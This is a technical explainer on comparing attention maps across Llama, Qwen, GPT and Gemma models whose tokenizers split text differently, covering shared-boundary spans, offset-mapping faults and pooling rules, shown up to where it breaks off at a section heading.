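# Tokenizer mismatch when comparing attention patterns across language model families

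## Attention maps, tokenizers and why the maps do not line up

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemma models are all transformers or close relatives of them. These neural networks hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of the text and update the vectors layer by layer. In the attention step, the vector for each piece takes in information from the others. The weights of that step form a table called an attention map. Researchers compare these maps to find out whether separately trained models handle text in similar ways.

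A token is whatever a model reads as one unit (a word, part of a word, a space or a symbol), and a tokenizer is the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens for a model. In a typical example from the Gemma documentation, "Derinkuyu is an underground city." becomes eight tokens, three for the place name (Der, ink, uyu) and one each for the common words and the full stop. Most English words are not split. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that the tokenizer of BERT, an early transformer, split about 8% of the words in their data. But each split shifts the position of every later token, so if two tokenizers split an early word into different numbers of tokens, they also number everything after it differently.

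### From scores to a map

Each layer of a transformer contains many heads, each of which computes its own attention map. GPT-2 small, which Vig and Belinkov (2019) study in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for every text. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024.

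Inside a head, every token gets three vectors, computed from its current one: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token *i* attends to token *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query of *i* with the key of *j* and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length *d*. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}\right)} \qquad \text{for } j \le i$$

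The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes each row sum to 1. The condition *j* ≤ *i* makes the attention causal, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Rows of the map stand for queries (the tokens that attend) and columns for keys (the tokens attended to). The head's output for token *i* is the sum of the value vectors of token *i* and all earlier tokens, each multiplied by its weight, so the weight measures how much token *j* counts in that output.

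An invented example makes this concrete. Model A reads "the unhappiness grew" as three tokens: *the*, *unhappiness*, *grew*. Suppose that for the query *grew* one of its heads computes the scores 1.10, 1.61 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 3, 5 and 2, which add up to 10, and the weights are therefore 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. With two more invented rows, the whole map is:

| Model A | the | unhappiness | grew |
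|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1.00 | | |
| **unhappiness** | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| **grew** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first row is 1.00 in any such map, because the first token has only itself to attend to.

Recent models depart from this picture, and some of the differences affect attention maps regardless of the tokenizer. In gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, each head has an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). If that term equalled 10 in the example, the last row would read 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10, which sums to 0.50. The other half of the attention would go to no token. Every second layer of gpt-oss also limits each token's attention to a band of 128 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with five local layers that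 span 1,024 tokens for every layer with full attention.

In the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, 30 of the 40 layers use linear attention, according to the Qwen team's model card. Linear attention updates a running summary of the text and never computes a softmax table, so only the other 10 layers have maps of the kind shown above. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba released the weights of a successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in December 2026, and that it also uses linear attention, combined with a sparse form. Alibaba kept the weights of the larger Qwen4-Max private, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, so nobody outside the company can read its attention. The same holds for OpenAI's flagship models, so "GPT" in a study of attention maps generally means GPT-2 or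 gpt-oss.

### The tokenizers of the four families

Llama 3, Qwen and the GPT models all use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build a BPE tokenizer, a developer starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The finished tokenizer applies the same merges to new text. GPT-2 introduced the byte-level version, according to the references in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026). This version can encode any text because it splits a character that has no token of its own into bytes, so a token can be smaller than a character. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran Qwen3.8's tokenizer on web text in many languages and found that such fragments made up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian, 1.3% in Korean and 45%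 in Amharic.

Before any merging, a fixed rule cuts the text into chunks, mostly at spaces and punctuation, and no token can cross a cut (*TokEval*, 2026). *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen3 and gpt-oss among the tokenizers that work this way. The rule normally leaves a space attached to the front of the next word.

Gemma's tokenizer comes from a different tool, SentencePiece, which treats the space as an ordinary character and replaces it with a visible mark. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) describes this mark, the Unicode character U+2581, and an option to add a space before the first word of a text. In practice, Gemma's tokens resemble those of the BPE families. In the Derinkuyu sentence, its tokens for "is" and "city" also begin with a space. The raw token strings still look different because GPT-2-style tokenizers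 replace the space with a different character. A script that compares token strings has to convert both characters back to spaces first.

Vocabulary size varies about fivefold across these models. *Towards Linguistically-Aware and Language-Independent Tokenization for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) gives 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. Llama 3 has 128,000. Meta took 100,000 of them from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, and added 28,000 for languages other than English. Gemma 3 has about 262,000, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports the same size and design for Gemma 4. Published counts for the same tokenizer can differ slightly depending on how many special tokens they include. For gpt-oss, *Incremental BPE Tokenization* gives 199,998, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* gives 200,019 and OpenAI's model card gives 201,088.

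Models in the same family can also use different tokenizers. The first Qwen models used a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, built by extending cl100k_base, OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4 (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023). The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same tokenizer, with 151,643 regular tokens, and Qwen3 stayed close to that size. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 use a larger vocabulary of 248,077 tokens. Qwen4 may differ again, which can be checked in its tokenizer file.

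Llama's vocabulary changed more abruptly. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) compared the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 with the vocabularies of later models and found that Llama 2 shares more tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o (13,324) than with Llama 3 (9,651). The vocabulary changed again in Llama 4, to 200,000 tokens.

The families differ most visibly in how they split numbers. Qwen and Gemma make every digit a separate token. Llama 3 and gpt-oss allow groups of up to three digits. GPT-2's splitting rule sets no limit, so the length of a group depends on which digit strings are in its vocabulary. The number 1234567 is seven tokens for Qwen or Gemma and three for Llama 3 or gpt-oss. The effect on a whole text depends on its subject. Zhang and colleagues found that digits made up 4.7% of Qwen3.8's tokens on English web pages and 14.9% on mathematics.

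The last difference is the start token, also called BOS (beginning of sequence), a special token that some models place before the text. Google DeepMind says that text given to Gemma 3 must start with this token, and that the user has to add it by hand or through a setting, since typing its name into the text does not produce it. With the usual settings of the Hugging Face library, through which most researchers load these models, Llama 3 and Gemma get a start token automatically, while GPT-2, Qwen and gpt-oss get none on plain text. Chat formatting changes this again by putting message markers around the text. Defaults also change between software releases, so it is worth taking a minute to print the first few tokens for every model in a comparison. The check matters because GPT-2 directs 57% of its attention, on average, to whatever token comes first, as Vig and Belinkov found.

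| Model | Ordinary tokens | Construction | Digits | Start token on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 50,000 | byte-level BPE | no fixed group size | no |
| gpt-oss | about 200,000 | byte-level BPE | groups of up to three | no |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | byte-level BPE | groups of up to three | yes |
| Qwen2, Qwen3 | about 152,000 | byte-level BPE | one per token | no |
| Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 | about 248,000 | byte-level BPE | one per token | no |
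| Gemma 3, Gemma 4 | about 262,000 | SentencePiece with byte-level encodings | one per token | yes |

These differences determine the size of the map. On a sample of English, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token and Llama 2's averages 3.17, so a text of 1,000 characters is about 254 tokens for Llama 3 and 315 for Llama 2. A map has one row and one column per token, so Llama 2's has roughly 55% more cells. The gap can be much larger for code. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) includes a short web-page template that is 430 tokens for GPT-2 and 257 for GPT-NeoX, an open model whose tokenizer has single tokens for runs of spaces. Causal attention can fill 92,665 cells in GPT-2's map of the template and 33,153 in GPT-NeoX's.

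Two tokenizers can have similar average token lengths and still split text in different places. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) measured Gemma 3 at 4.30 bytes per token and gpt-oss at 4.25 across its test languages, which would give attention maps of almost the same size. Even if both tokenizers produced the same number of tokens from a sentence, the seventh token could cover different text in each.

### One phrase, two maps

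The invented example shows what goes wrong in a comparison by position. Model B reads the same phrase, "the unhappiness grew", as five tokens: *the*, *un*, *happi*, *ness*, *grew*. Its fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is 5/3 on this phrase, where model A's is 1. One of B's heads produces this map:

| Model B | the | un | happi | ness | grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1.00 | | | | |
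| **un** | 0.60 | 0.40 | | | |
| **happi** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | | |
| **ness** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| **grew** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Entry (3,2), third row and second column, is 0.50 in both maps. In A, it is the attention from the verb *grew* to its subject, *unhappiness*. In B, it is the attention from *happi* to *un*, two fragments of the same word. The equal values are a coincidence, because the two cells describe unrelated pairs of tokens.

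Trimming B's map to its first three rows and columns to match the size of A's makes the problem worse. The trimmed block is identical to A's map, so any similarity measure will show perfect agreement, even though the block has lost the verb *grew* and every cell in which it attends to anything.

Entry (3,2) of A corresponds to three cells in the bottom row of B, which hold the attention from *grew* to *un*, *happi* and *ness* (0.10, 0.15 and 0.25). In the other direction, B has six cells for attention within the word "unhappiness", while A has one, the 0.40 on its diagonal. Comparing the maps first requires converting both to common units of text and choosing how to combine several cells into one.

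### Two routes from the tokenizer to the score

Models from the same family often share a tokenizer, as Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 do, while models from different families almost never do. This makes the tokenizer a confound for the typical claim that attention patterns are more similar within a family than across families, because a difference in the similarity scores could be due to either the family or the tokenizer.

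Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, compared attention maps from Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. In its simplest version, their method averages the maps of all heads and layers into one map per text, with one row and one column per token. For each map from one model, they used a standard measure of image similarity to find the closest match among another model's maps, and counted how often that match came from the same text. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B, the search succeeded 95.9% of the time in one direction and 92.9% in the other. The figures were 95.3% and 94.1% between Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.2-3B, but only 83.6% and 83.2% between Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma 2-2B.

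Similarity between tokenizers does not explain how the model pairs rank. Qwen2 and Llama 3 both built on OpenAI vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens and probably share many tokens, whereas Gemma's vocabulary has a separate origin. If tokenizer similarity determined the ranking, Gemma would match both of the others poorly, but it matches Llama about as well as Qwen does. Tokenizers may still affect the results, because each pair also differs in training data and architecture, and either difference could hide or exaggerate the tokenizer's effect.

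That share can affect the score in two ways. The first is through measurement. Even after both models have produced their maps, the score depends on how the researcher reconciles the maps' shapes. In the example, trimming the map produces a perfect match between unrelated cells. The attention from *grew* to "unhappiness" is 0.50 in model A, but in model B it is 0.50 if the researcher adds the three cells and 0.25 if they take the largest. The choice of method can therefore create false agreement or false difference.

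The second route is through the computation, because a model attends differently when its input is split differently. Two kinds of head that Vig and Belinkov observed in GPT-2 show how this can happen even when the heads do the same thing in both models. One kind puts nearly all of its attention on the previous token. In model A, such a head links *unhappiness* to *the*. In model B, only *un* attends to *the*, while *happi* and *ness* each attend to the fragment before them, so two thirds of the word's attention stays within the word. The other kind spreads its attention about evenly over all the tokens available to it. For the query *grew*, *unhappiness* gets one third of the attention in model A and three fifths in model B, because the word takes up three of the five positions in model B.

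Tokenization also directly affects how much text an attention window covers. The 128-token window in gpt-oss covers less text where the tokenizer splits words into more pieces, so a word just inside the window under one tokenizer can fall outside it under another. Experiments are needed to measure how much different tokenization changes a trained model's attention, since the model may learn to treat the fragments of a word as a unit.

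Tokenizer mismatch affects both the measurement and the model's computation, and the two effects need different remedies. Better ways of converting maps to common units can reduce the measurement error, in principle to zero. They cannot remove the effect on computation, because model B has already attended to *un*, *happi* and *ness* as separate tokens before its map is converted. To isolate that effect, a researcher has to change the tokens and run the model again.

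## Choosing units of text that both models share

Converting two maps to common units starts with recording where each token lies in the text, because those positions are the same for every model. Hugging Face's library can return them as an offset mapping, a list of the start and end of every token in the original text. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* presents it as a key capability of the library's "fast" tokenizers. Counting starts at 0, and a token's end is the position just after its last character. If each space belongs to the word that follows it, the 20 characters of "the unhappiness grew" have these ranges:

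| | Token ranges |
|---|---|
| **Model A** | *the* 0–3, *unhappiness* 3–15, *grew* 15–20 |
| **Model B** | *the* 0–3, *un* 3–6, *happi* 6–11, *ness* 11–15, *grew* 15–20 |

Researchers can also count in bytes, the units in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two and most emoji take four or more. Byte ranges are more precise than character ranges when a tokenizer splits a character into several tokens.

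Much of the work on choosing shared units comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Distillation has the same problem whenever the two models have different tokenizers.

### Words, characters or shared spans

Words are the easiest units to interpret because findings such as "this head links verbs to their subjects" are about words. The list of words also stays the same however many models are compared. For English, a script can split the text at spaces, or a linguistic word splitter can also separate punctuation and contractions.

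Tokens do not always fit inside words. For example, if a word splitter separates "/" from "day", the token "/day" spans two units. Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, found this token 55 times in 1,319 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and it has no counterpart across the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 vocabularies. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, decided against using words as units because tokenizers differ in how they clean up text, where they allow splits and which languages they cover. *CTPD* (2026), a distillation method, also uses exact character positions and treats word boundaries as only a heuristic.

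Single characters or bytes avoid this because they fit inside any token, and they too are the same for every model. But no model in these families attends to characters, so the researcher has to invent a value for each one by copying the token's value to all its characters or dividing it among them. The extra detail is not real, and long words fill more of the map than short ones. The maps also become large. A 1,000-character English text that Llama 3 splits into 254 tokens fills 32,385 cells of a causal map in tokens and 500,500 in characters.

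A shared-boundary span is the text between two consecutive points where both tokenizers end a token. No token crosses a span's edge, so every token belongs to exactly one span. Spans can be smaller than a word. In an example from Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, one tokenizer splits "formula" into *for*, *m* and *ula*, and another splits it into *form* and *ula*. Both have a boundary after "form", so the word contains two spans, "form" and "ula", whereas splitting the text by words would give one unit.

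On the mostly English data of Yang and colleagues, these spans are hardly larger than tokens. For Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, 98.17% of the spans contained a single token from each model, and for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, 90.55% did. However, a span like "ula" has no linguistic meaning, and the spans depend on which tokenizers are compared.

Small units are preferable because merging units can reduce the measured difference between two heads but never increase it. *SimCT* (2026), which presents another distillation method, proves this for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It also holds for the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose one head gives three neighbouring spans 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of its attention and another gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The total variation distance is 0.2. If the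 researcher merges the first two spans and adds their weights, both heads have 0.8 and 0.2, and the distance is 0. If the whole text were one unit, the distance between any two heads whose weights sum to 1 would be 0.

Shared-boundary spans are the best default for most comparisons. Words are better when the claim is about words, provided that the researcher handles tokens that cross word boundaries.

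### The shared-boundary algorithm

The following version combines the scan that Yang and colleagues describe with a rule for overlapping tokens from Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl:

1. Tokenize the whole text with both tokenizers and set aside special tokens such as the start token.
2. Open a span with the next unused token from each model.
3. Compare where the two sides end. Add the next token to the side that ends earlier, and repeat until both end at the same place.
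4. If the next token on either side starts before that place, add it to the span and go back to step 3.
5. Close the span, note which tokens it contains, and go back to step 2 until the text runs out.

The scan reads each token once, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Step 4 matters only when two tokens share a character.

In the running example, the first span opens with *the* on both sides. Both end at 3, so it closes at once. The second span opens with *unhappiness*, which ends at 15, and *un*, which ends at 6. Model B's side is behind, so the scan adds *happi* (now at 11) and *ness* (now at 15) before it closes the span. The third span holds *grew* from each model. When no two tokens share a character, the result is the same as intersecting the two sets of token ends:

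$$\{3, 15, 20\} \cap \{3, 6, 11, 15, 20\} = \{3, 15, 20\}$$

Model B's map therefore shrinks from five rows and columns to three, the same as model A's. How to combine the grouped cells is a separate decision, both for keys and for queries.

Here model B's cuts include all of model A's. *SimCT* has an example in which neither set contains the other: one tokenizer splits "happy" into *hap* and *py*, and another splits it into *ha*, *pp* and *y*. The scan proceeds as follows:

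| Step | First tokenizer ends at | Second tokenizer ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Open with *hap* and *ha* | 3 | 2 |
| Add *pp* | 3 | 4 |
| Add *py* | 5 | 4 |
| Add *y* | 5 | 5 |

The whole word becomes one span, with two tokens from one model and three from the other. No smaller unit would work, because a cut after two or four letters would break *hap* or *py*, and a cut after three would break *pp*. *SimCT* uses the same reasoning to prove the general case. If a span could be split into two parts made of whole tokens in both models, the split would be a shared boundary, and the span would already have ended there. Spans with several tokens from each model are rare. Yang and colleagues counted 0.06% between Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 and 1.58% between Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

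Some methods pair tokens more loosely. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, match each token to the first token of the other model that ends at the same place or later. For "happy", this pairs *hap* with *pp* and *py* with *y*, and leaves *ha* without a partner. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026), a method for passing one model's stored internal state to another, keeps both tokenizations and uses the midpoint of each sender token's character range to place it among the receiver's tokens. These rules suit hidden states, the vectors a model holds for each token, because each vector can carry information about the text before it. But when a token in an attention map has no partner, its column is dropped and the comparison omits its attention.

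### Two published uses

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl apply shared spans, which they call segments, to attention itself. Their aim is to give a model a new tokenizer without losing what it has learned. They train the vectors for the new tokens so that each segment contributes the same amount to the attention output as it did under the old tokenizer. For a text *s*, they require segments *s*₁ to *s*ₘ that satisfy, for every tokenizer *T* in the comparison,

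$$T(s_1) \circ T(s_2) \circ \cdots \circ T(s_m) = T(s)$$

where ∘ joins lists of tokens. In words, tokenizing the segments one at a time must give the same tokens as tokenizing the whole text. This rules out any segment boundary inside a token. Among the segmentations that meet the condition, they choose the one with the shortest segments. At least one always exists, since the whole text counts as a segment.

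In practice their algorithm takes the token ranges from the full text and starts a new segment only where neither model's next token overlaps the current segment. This is safer than tokenizing each segment separately, because some tokenizers add a space in front of whatever text they receive. Such a tokenizer could turn "ula" on its own into a different token from the *ula* in "formula".

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used shared boundaries to compare individual neurons instead of attention heads. They looked for neurons that respond to the same text in separately trained models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. For each pair of models, they ran about 10 million tokens of text through both, split the text at the byte positions where both tokenizers end a token, and averaged each neuron's activation over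 all the tokens that overlap each span. No token is used twice, because none crosses a shared boundary. They then correlated the averages between the two models.

### Adding more tokenizers

Comparing four model families requires token boundaries that all four tokenizers share. Each additional tokenizer can remove boundaries from the shared set but cannot add any, so the spans of text between boundaries stay the same or get longer.

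Adding a third model can remove every shared boundary inside a number. In 1234567, Qwen's single digits and Llama 3's groups (123, 456 and 7) share boundaries after the third, sixth and seventh digits, which gives three spans. If GPT-2 splits the number into 12, 345 and 67, its boundaries come after the second, fifth and seventh digits. All three models then share only the boundary at the end of the number, which leaves a single span.

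The alternative is to find separate spans for each pair of models, as Dravid and colleagues did. For results across three families, they compared one model with each of the other two and kept its neurons that had a match in both. This works for yes-or-no matches but is riskier for similarity scores, because coarser spans hide more of the differences between two models. Qwen and Gemma have slightly coarser spans than Qwen and Llama, which by itself could make Qwen and Gemma look more alike. A study that ranks pairs of models should score them all on the spans common to every model, even if it also reports finer scores for each pair.

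### Spaces and double counting

Offset mappings most often differ in whether a word's range includes the space before it. In *Qwen tokenizer, omit Ġ from offset_mapping*, a forum user reports that the ranges from a Qwen3 tokenizer include the space. The trim_offsets setting in Hugging Face's library removes spaces from the ranges. R Documentation's *Byte Level post processor* lists the setting as on by default in one component, but the Qwen3 case shows that users cannot rely on that default.

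With trimming, *grew* runs from 16 to 20 instead of from 15 to 20. An algorithm that requires both tokens to start at the same place, such as Yang and colleagues', would fail to match *grew* with its untrimmed counterpart. The scan above still works because it compares ends. It can fail in code, where trimming also removes the line break at the end of a token such as "):" followed by a new line. The simplest fix is to turn off trimming for both tokenizers.

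Spaces also cause double counting, which happens when a token straddles two words and the researcher sums every token that overlaps each word. Suppose a script cuts "the unhappiness grew" after each space instead of before it. The words then run from 0 to 4, 4 to 16 and 16 to 20. Model A's *unhappiness* token starts at 3, so it overlaps the first word by a single space, and its whole weight counts there as well as in the second word. For the query *grew*, the totals become:

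| | the | unhappiness | grew | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, both models** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| **Model A, double counted** | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| **Model B, double counted** | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.30 |

The two models give the same attention to each word, but the faulty totals differ by 0.40 on "the". Model B's error is smaller because only the fragment *un* crosses the first boundary, while in model A the whole word does. The error therefore depends on the tokenizer but looks like a difference in attention between the models.

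Attaching each space to the following word fixes this example. A more general solution, which also handles tokens such as "/day", is to treat the word list as another tokenizer and run the shared-boundary algorithm on it together with both models' tokenizers. When a token overlaps more than one word, the algorithm merges those words into one unit.

### Broken and shifted ranges

Offset mappings can also be wrong. In *tokenizer offset_mapping is incorrect*, a post on Hugging Face's site, Aflt98 printed the ranges that Llama 3.1's tokenizer gave for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". They were 0–0, 3–3, 9–9 and so on, so each token corresponded to an empty piece of text. *BUGs on offset-mapping* shows the same fault in Llama 3, where "Suppose", which the tokenizer splits in two, has correct ranges but the tokens after it do not. The chip company Cerebras wrote a replacement tokenizer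 class, *CustomLlama3Tokenizer*, because it considered Hugging Face's offsets "buggy".

These reports concern particular software versions, so a researcher should test the one they have installed. In both printed examples, only the token ends are wrong. Setting each token's end to the next token's start, and the last token's end to the length of the text, restores the ranges.

*Issues with offset_mapping values* describes an older fault in which the range for every word but the first starts at 1 instead of 0, so the word's first letter is missing. A second user connects the problem with a setting that adds a space before the text.

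Rebuilding the ranges from decoded text, which a tokenizer produces by turning tokens back into characters, can misplace them. A proposed *fix* for Llama 3.1's tokenizer shows that default decoding turns "x != y" into "x!= y", which removes a space and shifts every later position by one. Turning off clean_up_tokenization_spaces prevents this.

Another source of shifts is normalization, in which a tokenizer rewrites the text before splitting it. Unicode can store "é" as one character or as "e" plus a separate accent, and a form of normalization called NFC combines the pair into the single character. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*, the library tracks how the rewritten text lines up with the original. A script that calculates positions from token lengths loses that link, and its positions drift after the first accented letter. Applying NFC to the text before passing it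 to either tokenizer prevents these shifts. Yang and colleagues apply NFC only when they check that the two sides of a span decode to the same text.

The algorithm needs step 4 to handle characters split over several tokens. Character offset mappings usually give every fragment the range of the whole character, so an emoji that is three tokens for one model produces three identical ranges. Without step 4, a scan would close the span after the first fragment and leave out the other two. This matters little for English, but such fragments are common in languages such as Amharic. Byte ranges, as in the work of Dravid and colleagues, give each fragment a distinct range.

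*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a study of differences between the internal features of two models, aligns tokens by comparing their decoded text. Its algorithm compares one token from each model and, if they differ, adds tokens to the shorter side until the texts match. For example, it pairs *1989* with *198* and *9*. The algorithm aligned 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and 991 for gpt-oss and a version of Qwen3 trained by DeepSeek. Most of the failures involved curly quotation marks, emoji, arrows or box-drawing characters.

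Those rates are good, but the algorithm stops at the first mismatch it cannot resolve and keeps only the text before it. *CAST* (2026), which also matches decoded text, discards unusually large or unreliable spans. Dropping text in either way is risky for attention maps, because discarding a span deletes its column, and the remaining weights in a row no longer show where all the attention went. A study that drops text should report how much attention it lost.

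Comparing raw token strings instead of decoded text can understate how much vocabulary two models share, because Gemma marks spaces with a different character. Gorbett and Jana report that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 share 6.3% of their combined vocabulary. Yang and colleagues compare decoded text, and their counts imply about 30%. For Qwen and Llama, which use the same space mark, the two figures are nearly equal, at 64% and 63%. The different space mark therefore probably explains the gap for Gemma, although Gorbett and Jana do not discuss it.

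### Languages without spaces and unequal coverage

In Chinese, Japanese and Thai, splitting at spaces can turn a whole sentence into one "word". Word splitters exist for these languages, but they do not always agree. The Japanese 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis) divides correctly into 東京 (Tokyo) and 都 (metropolis), but it could also be split into the words 東 (east) and 京都 (Kyoto). Shared-boundary spans don't require deciding where words begin and end, which is one reason Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl prefer them.

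Language also affects how much text fits within a token limit. Studies often cut every text to a fixed number of tokens, such as 512, and that number covers different amounts of text for different models. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl measured the average number of characters per token for Gemma 3 and Qwen3, from which the coverage of 512 tokens follows:

| Language | Gemma 3, characters per token | Qwen3, characters per token | Gemma 3, text in 512 tokens | Qwen3, text in 512 tokens |
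|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.32 | 4.36 | 2,212 | 2,232 |
| German | 3.97 | 3.47 | 2,033 | 1,777 |
| Arabic | 2.85 | 2.60 | 1,459 | 1,331 |
| Swahili | 2.98 | 2.58 | 1,526 | 1,321 |
| Japanese | 1.68 | 1.49 | 860 | 763 |

The difference is negligible in English, but in German Gemma's input includes about 256 characters that Qwen's does not. If the software cuts off the end of the text, the researcher can trim both maps at the last shared boundary, because attention is causal and the extra text has not affected the earlier rows. If it cuts off the beginning, the two models have different context for every row, and the researcher has to run the comparison again. Cutting the text by characters before tokenizing, to a length that fits every model's limit, avoids both problems.

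### Checks before pooling

A few quick tests catch nearly all of these faults:

- **Print the pieces.** Cut the original text at each token's start and end. Empty strings, missing first letters and missing spaces are visible at a glance.
- **Count the coverage.** Exactly one span should cover each character (or byte), and each ordinary token should belong to exactly one span. Special tokens need separate treatment. Yang and colleagues match them by role, start token with start token, because they correspond to no text.
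- **Add up the rows.** When the researcher sums attention over the tokens in each span and keeps special tokens as separate columns, every row must have the same total as before. In most models that is 1, and in gpt-oss it is less. A total of 1.70 means double counting.
- **Align a tokenizer with itself.** Every span should contain one token from each side, except where a character takes several tokens.
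- **Look at the span sizes.** On ordinary English, a share of one-to-one spans far below the 98% and 91% that Yang and colleagues found for their Llama and Gemma pairs suggests a fault in the ranges. The longest spans are worth reading individually, since a single bad offset can merge a whole paragraph.

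## Pooling attention over words and characters

Shared spans set the size of the new map, but its values depend on how the original cells are combined, or pooled. In model B, the attention from "unhappiness" to itself occupies six cells, which must be pooled into one. This requires two rules. The key rule (sum, mean or maximum) combines attention *to* the tokens of a span, and the query rule (mean, first token or last token) combines attention *from* them. The choice of either rule can change how similar two heads look.

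### The pooling formula

For a text of *n* tokens and *m* spans, the pooled map is

$$W = Q A S^{\top}$$

*A* is the model's attention map, with *n* rows and *n* columns, and *W* is the new map, with *m* of each. *S* has one row per span and one column per token, with a 1 where the token belongs to the span and a 0 elsewhere. *Q* has the same shape and holds the query rule: each of its rows gives the shares in which a span's tokens contribute to the result, and the shares add up to 1. For model B and the phrase "the unhappiness grew", with the mean as the query rule, the two matrices are

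$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying *A* by the transpose of *S* adds up the columns that belong to the same span. Model B's map then has three columns but still has five rows:

| Model B, keys summed | the | unhappiness | grew |
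|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1.00 | | |
| **un** | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| **happi** | 0.30 | 0.70 | |
| **ness** | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| **grew** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Multiplying by *Q* merges the three middle rows into one and leaves the rows for *the* and *grew* unchanged. Those two rows already equal model A's. The merged row depends on the query rule, and the corresponding row in model A has 0.60 and 0.40. Distances here and below are total variation distances, where 0 means that two rows are identical and 1 means that they do not overlap.

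| Query rule | "unhappiness" to "the" | "unhappiness" to itself | Distance from model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (*un*) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Last token (*ness*) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The two maps are therefore identical under one rule and clearly different under another. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence for favouring the first token in general.

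Summing over keys keeps every row's total at 1. To see why, write **1** for a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by it gives the row totals. Each token belongs to exactly one span, which means that $S^{\top}\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. The rows of *A* and *Q* also sum to 1, so

$$W\mathbf{1} = Q A S^{\top}\mathbf{1} = Q A \mathbf{1} = Q\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$$

Averaging over keys breaks the first step. It divides each row of *S* by the number of tokens in the span, so a token in a three-token word counts for only a third. Model B's row for "grew" becomes 0.30, 0.17 and 0.20, which adds up to 0.67. The averaging causes this shortfall, so a researcher who averages has to renormalise each row, dividing it by its total, before comparing it with another model's row. In gpt-oss, rows sum to less than 1 even before averaging because some attention goes to no token. Renormalising removes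 the information about how much, while summing preserves it.

The proof assumes that the start token, if the model has one, gets its own span. If a script leaves that span out of *S*, each row sums to less than 1, and the missing amount is the attention that the start token received in that row.

### Combining attention to a word

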